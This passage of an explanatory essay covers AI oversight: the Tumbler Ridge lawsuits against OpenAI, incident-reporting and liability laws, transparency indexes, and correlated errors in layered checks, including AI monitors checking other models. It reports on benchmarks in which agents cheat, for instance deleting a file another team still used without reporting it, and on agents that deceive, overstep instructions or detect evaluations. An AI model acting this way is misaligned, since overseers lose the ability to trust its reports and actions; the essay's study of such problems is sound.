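Much of the rest is disputed. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, in April. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people present at the shooting filed another 30 complaints in September. British Columbia's government sued later that month.

| Disputed point | The plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's answer |
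|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the account looked | Investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | The account did not meet the threshold for a referral |
| Who decided | Senior people overruled the investigators | Neither Altman nor Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, took part |
| Why | To protect the company's image and value | Public relations and the company's value played no part |
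| What ChatGPT did | It discussed violence with her and told her how to get round its safeguards | It refused over 1,800 prompts and recommended professional help over 500 times |

The plaintiffs' account of who made the decision has changed. According to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), the April complaints blamed Altman and other leaders, and one cited a Wall Street Journal article about the internal discussions. The September complaints blamed Lehane or someone under him, but did so "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* describes a December complaint alleging that the company twice rejected the investigators' recommendation. In a statement to Bond, OpenAI's chief strategy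 officer, Jason Kwon, said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. He denied that Lehane was involved but did not name who made the decision.

The threshold matters as much as who applied it. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so reviewers who looked for an imminent plan might have found none even if the danger was real. OpenAI has since changed its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a case can now qualify even if the user has not mentioned a target, means or time, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. OpenAI also promised Canada that it would give Canadian police direct contacts, get better at detecting banned users who return, and regularly review the levels at which its software flags violence.

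A lower threshold for reporting users can cause harm. Many people write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel, and real threats are so rare that most of a detector's alarms are false. A mistaken report could send armed police to the home of a distressed teenager. Users who expect to be reported may also stop telling a chatbot things that would have led it to recommend help. These risks are good reasons to write the criteria carefully and have experts apply them, but they don't justify letting a company set the criteria alone.

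Before the attack, no outside forum could question OpenAI's decision, because nobody outside knew of it. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, complained to Bond that the only people examining safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". After the attack, Canadian ministers summoned the company. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the AI minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. This request went beyond the single case. Other people whom OpenAI had judged under the old threshold might also have been dangerous, just as other Australians had debts like the ones the tribunal cancelled.

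A court can order the release of records that a company refuses to give a minister. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December a federal judge in California rejected the company's request to keep the conversations in the court files sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, for example of guidance on making weapons (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

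The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI owes the victims anything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it had no legal duty to warn, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The court is due to hear that argument on 11 February 2027. If the cases go to trial, the plaintiffs will also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The police already knew the attacker and had once removed guns from her home, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). That history might have led them to take a report seriously, but their earlier action had not prevented the attack.

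### Where the blame goes

When an automated system causes harm, the person closest to it often takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over a system absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it.

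*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed the police investigation. The police chief also blamed the investigators, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did poor work, but they were not the ones who chose to use such an unreliable tool in a largely Black city, when software of this kind was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

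An operator can be at fault and still get more than their share of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators criticised both the driver and the company, which had poor procedures for assessing risk and did little to check that its drivers were paying attention, even though people who supervise a system that rarely fails tend to stop watching.

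Higher up, responsibility can be spread across so many people that no one seems responsible enough to answer for the result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In the Robodebt case, one department had the legal advice and another ran the scheme with data from the tax office. At the insurer, a supplier sells the document reader, engineers connect it to the payment software, a manager sets the staffing level, and a reviewer approves a wrong decision after 95 seconds. Each of them can blame someone else, and the reviewer is the easiest to identify because their name is on the file.

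A company can reduce both problems by naming one senior person who answers for the whole system and has the authority to switch it off. Without that authority, the senior person too would take the blame for harm they had no power to stop.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green argues that many governments have built this misplaced blame into policy. He collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about disputed tools for predicting crime or child neglect. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

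He finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that they ask people to do something most evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, as when American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained more people. None of the policies that call for meaningful oversight says what that means.

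The second flaw follows from the first, because an ineffective reviewer makes a bad system look safe. Leaders then feel able to adopt it and can blame the reviewer later. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve the whole problem. If a surveillance tool violates people's rights, correcting its errors makes the tool easier to defend.

Some evidence is more favourable to reviewers. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the Swedish mammography trial later showed that experts and software can work well together. But these findings fit his main demand that an agency show its own arrangement works before relying on it.

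His remedy has two stages:

1. The agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. It has to show that the use is not one that should be banned outright, that the decision suits an algorithm, and that the algorithm is accurate and fair. If people are to oversee it, the agency tests this with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job. It also plans how to monitor them afterwards.
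2. The agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Green takes as a model Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

The first stage would be expensive for a small agency. Suppose staff using a tool get 90% of decisions right, and the agency wants to know whether a better review process raises this to 92%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions it needs under each process is roughly

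*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.92, this gives about 3,200 decisions for each process. At ten minutes per decision, the test would take more than 1,000 hours of staff time. It would also need cases with known correct answers, and someone would have to repeat at least part of it after a major update.

The second stage needs expertise too. Council members may not be able to tell a sound study from a poor one that a vendor has written for the agency. New York's consumer protection department only had to check published bias audits against fairly specific rules, but it found only one potential violation where the state's auditors found at least 17.

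In Green's defence, his plan puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool. An agency that cannot afford to test an arrangement for high-stakes decisions may not be able to run it safely. He would also apply the process only above some threshold of importance. Agencies could cut the cost further by sharing tests of the same product, though each would still have to test the product with its own staff and cases. The objection is stronger where the existing human decisions are bad, because a long approval process delays an improvement.

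Robodebt is a harder test for the plan. The government produced a written proposal but left out the legal advice that would have stopped the scheme. Because a dishonest author can leave such things out of a justification, the second stage matters more than the first. Welfare lawyers who read a public proposal in 2015 could have pointed out the missing legal basis before anyone received a demand. By the time critics objected publicly in 2017, the scheme was already running, and the government could carry on with it.

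### How quickly must a developer report an incident?

Green's remedy is mainly about decisions to adopt a system. When something goes wrong, incident-reporting laws require developers to tell an authority within a fixed time.

| Law | Who must report | Main deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident | In practice, once the postponed high-risk rules begin, from December 2027 |
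| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | From January 2027 |

The EU shortens its reporting deadline to ten days when someone has died and to two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California and Illinois require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the warning goes to the police or another public safety authority (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

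Illinois's three-day deadline leaves little time to investigate a failure in a complex system, but the first report can be brief. It gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU also lets developers send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A short deadline is therefore reasonable if the authority treats the first report as provisional.

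The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. The EU's "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by hiring software could count. The Illinois law covers much rarer events, including injury or death caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

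None of the three state laws was designed for a case like Tumbler Ridge. They address incidents such as a model escaping control or being stolen, whereas an account belonging to someone who may be planning a shooting is a warning about a person. The Illinois whistleblower protections have the same gap. They cover safety staff who disclose a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act, so they probably wouldn't cover an investigator who went to the police about one threatening user.

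A reporting deadline also has no effect until somebody notices the incident. Anthropic's staff found one of the company's security incidents seven months after it happened. Even if a 72-hour rule had covered it, the 72 hours would have started only then. A company that monitors its systems badly therefore has fewer incidents to report, unless the law also penalises it for failing to look.

Under Illinois's AI safety law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that victims have no right to sue under it.

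### What liability adds

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Damages go to the person who was hurt, unlike a fine, which goes to the state. A lawsuit also lets victims obtain evidence without waiting for a regulator to investigate, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are doing. Because a company cannot know in advance how much it may have to pay, it has a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has listed.

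Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. This is difficult when the evidence is inside a model that only the developer can examine. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes some claims easier by treating software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

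Courts can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer can be liable for defects it introduces in later updates. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, which gives the victim a practical way around the problem of many hands and leaves the companies to divide the cost.

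The new rules apply only to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software could use them. They do not cover purely financial loss or discrimination in itself, so they would not help the insurer's customer who received €480 instead of €4,800.

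That customer can still sue for breach of contract, and €4,320 may be worth the trouble. Someone who has lost €60 probably won't sue, even if thousands of others have lost the same amount. Class actions can help by combining small claims, as in Australia, but people first have to find out that the same system harmed them all.

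## What does publishing information add?

Published information is one way for people harmed by the same faulty system to learn about one another, which they must do before they can act together. It can also reach people whom no auditor or regulator would think to ask, and it usually costs less than an audit. But it gives nobody the power to order a change, so its effect depends on who reads it and what they can do next.

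| Kind of information | What it contains | Who can use it | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to an affected person | That software made or influenced a decision and, ideally, why | That person and their advisers | Correcting a mistake or appealing |
| Register of systems in use | The names and purposes of an organisation's systems | Residents, journalists, legislators | Finding out that a system exists and asking about it |
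| Developer's report on a model | Intended uses, test results, safeguards | Deployers, researchers, regulators | Choosing a model and checking the developer's claims |
| Incident database | Descriptions of failures and harms | Developers, deployers, researchers | Learning how systems fail |
| Outsider's measurements | Test results from someone who does not work for the developer | Deployers, journalists, rival developers | Comparing systems and challenging a developer's figures |

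Some publications are mixtures. For the bias audits that New York employers post, an outsider does the measuring, but the employer chooses the outsider.

### From publication to change

Disclosure works only if the information is true, reaches someone who can use it, and makes sense to them. That person then has to respond, and the organisation has to change something as a result.

The invented insurer wrongly decides 1,500 of the minority group's claims, and only 45 of those customers appeal and win. Suppose 1,200 of the 1,500 letters give the true reason for the decision, and 900 customers read it. Only 300 understand it, because the insurer writes in one language. Of these, 60 appeal and 45 win. If the insurer translated its letters and doubled the number who understood them, 90 might win, but 1,410 wrong decisions would remain. The software would also keep making the same errors until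 somebody asked why these customers were winning their appeals.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar losses in older kinds of disclosure. Nutrition labels are a popular model for AI transparency, but US regulators rarely check them. In random samples from 1994, 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the two responsible agencies later stopped random checks. Americans who take out a federal home loan face 50 disclosure forms, too many for most borrowers to absorb, and the forms have not stopped predatory lending.

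Companies may also respond unhelpfully to a disclosure rule. After food makers had to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a company is less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could likewise satisfy a rule by listing thousands of data sources, or by writing only "publicly available online content", without telling anyone much.

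Shen and colleagues recommend writing complex disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to others. This is a good way to handle too much detail, as long as the person affected still gets a short notice of their own.

### What three readers need from the insurer

When software refuses a patient's insurance claim, the patient needs to know that software made the decision, which facts it used, and how to reach a person who can change the decision. An explanation such as "Our records show no clinic at this address" is useful because the patient can ring the clinic. Knowing that the system has an overall error rate of 2% doesn't help the patient work out whether this refusal was a mistake.

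A journalist needs figures about many customers and the method behind them. If the insurer publishes an error rate of 0.18% for every group, the most valuable addition would be a note that the rate counts only successful appeals. The journalist could then ask, without seeing anyone's claim file, how many people appeal and whether minority customers appeal less often.

A regulator needs the claim files, so that it can decide a sample of claims again, and the internal messages that show who ignored a warning. The insurer can't publish most of this material without exposing its customers' private information, so the regulator needs a legal power to demand it.

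Laws often require information that suits none of the people they are supposed to help. Shen and colleagues give the example of a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to say whether their training data include personal information. People who want to know whether their own information is included would need a way to search the data, which no current law provides.

### Companies that changed after an audit named them

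The best-known evidence that publicity can improve a product comes from audits of software that classifies faces by sex. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades published error rates for products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products on the same benchmark and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

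All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the largest improvement, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%.

The study was not an experiment and has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so it is unclear whether those two companies were improving too. The named companies may already have been working on the problem. They also knew which benchmark they had done poorly on and could have focused on images like those in it. Still, such large improvements within months make it likely that the publicity helped.

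The conditions were unusually favourable because each company had a single, easily understood number, competitors its customers could switch to, and engineers who could fix the fault. By contrast, a welfare office that publishes a high error rate does not risk losing its claimants to a competitor.

### A register without a check

Government agencies have less reason to fear bad publicity, and residents often don't know which systems those agencies use. A register is meant to give residents that information. New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies report, and says the March 2026 edition contained a record number.

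In August 2026 the State Comptroller reported that New York City had only partly followed his 2023 recommendations on governing AI, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, still has no complete inventory of them, and has no formal process for hearing the public's concerns. Some of its risk assessments are voluntary.

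A record number of entries could therefore mean that agencies are using more tools or reporting more of them. An agency may leave out a tool because it forgot, or because its staff don't consider the tool AI. For example, a register limited to machine learning could easily have missed Australia's Robodebt scheme. The city could find some omissions by comparing the register with its software contracts, which finance staff keep for other reasons.

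Even a complete list would be of limited use to a resident with nowhere to send a complaint. The City Council has passed laws creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine agencies' tools and set up a complaints process. The office was due to exist by June 2026. When Route Fifty published its report, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more about the office's work.

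### Scoring developers on what they disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 questions, such as whether a company discloses how much energy it used to train its main model. The average score in this edition, the third and latest, was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

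The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team changed the questions and made several of them harder. The set of companies also changed, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, whereas every company had submitted a report in 2024. Still, some of the decline since 2024 reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

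Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a public ranking may discourage extreme secrecy without producing much openness. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments can demand answers that individual users can't.

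A high score on the index means that a company has disclosed a lot, not that its model is safe. A developer could earn the point for publishing its risk tests even if the results were poor. The index also cannot show whether undisclosed tests had worse results than the ones a company chose to publish. Checking that requires access to the company's records.

### California's "trust but verify" law

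California's SB 53 requires developers to publish some information and to give other information only to the state. California Assembly staff described the bill as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

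*California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers of frontier AI models to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a report in which it summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part.

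The state also receives confidential incident reports. Normally every three months, the developer also sends it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Employees can report dangers to the attorney general. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

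These duties give state officials several accounts to compare. If a developer promises a test in its public framework and an employee reports that nobody ran it, the attorney general has a discrepancy to investigate. However, the developer writes most of these accounts, and the publication rules don't require it to hire an outside evaluator. The independent verification organisations that California created in September 2026 could carry out some of the missing checks.

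*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews the law a year after it passed. In that year, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so some previously hypothetical risks are now documented. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. But California still has to settle basic matters, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also recommends that the state strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

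That last concern is well founded, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If a model broke into someone else's database, the break-in would usually qualify only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The public will learn even less than the state, because its first official information about these incidents will be an annual summary of anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Other states copied the law in its first year, but there was not yet evidence that it makes AI safer.

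### Promises that changed quietly

One part of SB 53 can already be measured, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) did this for seven developers and then looked at what each had told the public about its changes.

Eight of the revisions, containing 392 material changes to the companies' commitments, came with some explanation, such as a list of changes or a blog post. For 30% of the changes, the explanation did not mention even the general subject. For another 34%, it named the commitment or the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. A reader who relied on the company's explanation would therefore have missed or misunderstood 64% of the changes.

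Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The changes counted include those in four xAI revisions that came with no explanation. Companies did not clearly explain 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

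Zhu found no improvement after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The unclear share was 60% in earlier revisions and 67% in later ones, but eight revisions are far too few to judge the law's effect. AI models did much of the classification, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Their classifications often differed on whether an explanation was clear or only partial, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%. The tendency to weaken commitments also appeared when other models repeated part of the work.

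The law requires a company to justify a change, but the company can do that without listing everything it changed. Zhu would require a list of every material change and its direction. This would take developers little work, since they already have both versions, and it would help auditors, who might otherwise mistake a weakened promise for the original standard. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, but not of its largest one, in which 58 of 86 changes lacked a clear explanation.

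### Outsiders who publish their own tests

An outsider's tests don't depend on what a developer chooses to disclose. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), this test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

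OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a customer can't judge a model by its maker. An insurer choosing a model to handle claims could use these results to rule out the worst candidates. It would still have to test the rest with its own tools and instructions, because it can't predict from 25 scenarios written by somebody else how often an agent will cheat on insurance claims.

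Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. This guards against the kind of targeted improvement that may have inflated the face-analysis companies' results, but it also makes Gray Swan's results harder for outsiders to check. As a security company, Gray Swan may also benefit from public concern about unsafe agents. Tests by several independent groups would reduce both problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute is one such group. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so a developer's published test score may mislead even if the developer reports it honestly.

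### What incident counts can't show

Incident databases are more useful for learning how systems fail than for measuring how often they do. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful incidents a year, and people report 2% of them to a public database. After a scandal, journalists look for similar cases and the reported share rises to 6%. The count goes from 20 to 60, although the systems are no more dangerous. Interest may then fade and the count fall, which could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

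Collections by specialists depend less on the news, but their compilers still select cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is an AI evaluator's collection of cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived someone. It leaves out some of the cheating that the evaluator found in its own tests, so its totals don't show how often such behavior occurs. Its compilers note that no agent in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, and conclude that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is encouraging, but an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in such a collection.

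A developer can still turn each case into a test for its own agents.

### Secrets worth keeping

Companies object that disclosure can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and sometimes they are right. If the insurer published the exact signs of fraud its software looks for, fraudsters would avoid them. But the insurer could publish its refusal rates and measurement methods without helping fraudsters. Cen and Alur describe how US car makers have to publish fuel economy figures, which a government agency can audit. Drivers can use these figures without the car makers having to reveal their engine designs.

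Secrecy is hardest to assess when a developer uses a model only inside the company, because outsiders cannot test it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a list of information to disclose about such models. It acknowledges that developers might treat the list as the most they have to disclose, and that news of a rival's progress in automating AI research might make them race harder. The paper argues that the second risk is small because disclosure would improve outside oversight. This argument is persuasive for reports to a regulator, but less so for publication, which also informs competitors.

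### Seeing is not controlling

A deeper objection applies even to complete and accurate disclosures. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can look inside a system without understanding it, and understand it without having any power over it. Disclosure may even shift the burden onto the public to study the information and protect themselves. For example, a welfare claimant who learns how an agency calculated a false debt still owes the money until someone with authority cancels it.

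The objection is right about information alone, but people often need information before they can use the power they have. Australian lawyers could challenge Robodebt in court only after they understood how the department calculated the debts. The face-analysis companies improved their products without a court order, probably because they cared about their customers and reputations. Where customers can't leave and the organisation doesn't mind criticism, publication needs a court or regulator that can compel a change.

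## Are several layers of oversight better than one?

The usual reason for combining several forms of oversight is that one can cover gaps in another. For example, a journalist can publicise a problem that a court might never hear about, but the journalist cannot compel the organisation to change, whereas a court can. The table rates each form against six kinds of failure. "Good" means the form will probably reveal or stop the failure if competent people carry it out with enough time and access.

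| Failure | Item-level review | Aggregate monitoring | Independent audit | Institutional accountability | Public transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible single error | Good | Poor | Poor | Some | Some |
| A difference between groups | Poor | Good | Good | Some | Some |
| Drift | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| A rare, severe event | Some | Poor | Some | Some | Some |
| Concealment by the organisation | Poor | Poor | Some | Good | Some |
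| A wrong purpose | Poor | Poor | Some | Good | Some |

These ratings are judgements. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the mechanisms without measuring how well they work.

Monitoring rates poorly on a visible single error because it may count the misread repair bill as an error without getting the customer the missing money. Audits rate poorly on drift because their findings go out of date, although an auditor can check whether the organisation is watching for drift.

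No form of oversight does well against rare, severe events. Random samples will usually contain none. Reviewers can stop such an event only if someone has worked out in advance which actions are dangerous and allowed time to examine them. Regulators and incident databases mostly help prevent such an event from happening again.

Accountability is effective against concealment only where the body demanding an account can compel evidence, as the public inquiry into Robodebt could. Reviewers and analysts are poor at detecting a wrong purpose because a system that harms people as intended makes no errors for them to find.

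### Holes that line up

The best-known argument for layers comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error: models and management* (2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. A hazard causes harm only when it passes through a hole in every slice, so adding a slice should make harm less likely.

Reason separated active failures, which are mistakes by people in direct contact with a system, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and may go unnoticed for years. At the invented insurer, a claims handler who approves a bill without opening it commits an active failure. The staffing level that leaves 95 seconds per claim is a latent condition. Latent conditions are the greater danger to a layered system because one can weaken several layers. If the insurer cuts its budget, for instance, reviewers have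 less time and analysts label fewer claims.

Engineers call a similar principle defence in depth. In a typical nuclear reactor, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a sealed cooling circuit surrounds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the circuit. Radioactive material has to get through all three barriers to escape.

The argument for several layers of oversight depends on the layers failing separately. The Fukushima plant had many backup generators, but in 2011 one tsunami flooded nearly all of them.

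### How much does a second check add?

Suppose that two checks each miss a share *q* of errors, and that their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely. A correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. The share that gets past both is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If two independent checks each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. The first term is the share both would miss by chance, and the second is the extra share caused by correlation.

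Suppose the insurer had two checks this good, both far better than its hurried reviewers. One check alone would miss 2,000 of the insurer's 10,000 wrong decisions.

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Wrong decisions left | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 400 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 800 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1,200 | 40% |
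| 1 | 20% | 2,000 | 0% |

A second check still helps at a correlation of 0.5, but an insurer that assumed independence would expect 400 wrong decisions and have 1,200.

The insurer could estimate the correlation by planting 300 wrong decisions and putting each through both checks. If each check missed 60, about 12 should get past both by chance. If 36 got past both instead, the correlation would be about 0.5.

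Two checks can have correlated misses even if neither influences the other, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and both checks catch them all, while each check misses 40% of the rest. Each check then misses 20% of all errors. If neither influences the other, 16% of the difficult errors get past both checks. That is 8% of all errors, and the correlation between the two checks' misses is 0.25. Complete independence is therefore an unrealistic assumption for almost any pair of checks.

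### Why checks miss the same things

Checks that rely on the same records all miss what those records leave out. If the insurer's list of claims omits 12,000 that an older version of the software decided, analysts who work from the list and an auditor who samples from it will both miss every error in those claims.

A shared measure can do more damage, because it makes the layers appear to confirm one another. If the insurer counts only successful appeals as errors, its analysts, its auditor and its public reports could all give an error rate of 0.18%. A reader would see three sources that agree, although all three are wrong for the same reason.

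People who depend on the same company for their pay, including an auditor who wants another contract, may have the same reasons to overlook a problem.

Tests can also share a weakness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A developer could therefore run ten different tests and be misled by all of them.

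### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, as with the automated check on a coding agent's actions. The similarity of models' errors is therefore a practical problem.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar models' answers were after adjusting for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. This adjusted similarity was higher among more capable models. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

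*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture. The 60% figure leaves out cases where only one model was wrong, so it is not a correlation and can't be used in the formula above.

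*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a later study, comes closer to what the formula requires. It compared pairs of models, drawn from 15 openly available ones, on whether they judged the same claims to be true. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their errors had a correlation of 0.25. With that correlation, two checks that each miss 20% of problems would together miss twice as many as independent checks would.

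The researchers also tried probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This was because the probes were more accurate, not because the models' internals provided more independent evidence, as they might if models reached similar answers in different ways. The probes' errors had a correlation of 0.28 and were harder to detect.

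With a correlation of 0.25, a second model can still catch many of the errors the first one misses. However, the researchers point out that the correlation may be higher when a model checks text that another model wrote, and the results do not cover the strongest commercial models. An organisation using a second model as a safeguard should probably choose one from another developer and measure how often both models miss the same planted errors.

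### When another safeguard makes things worse

Correlation limits the benefit of adding another layer, and the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that another layer can also do harm. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he questioned the assumption that hiring more guards makes nuclear sites safer.

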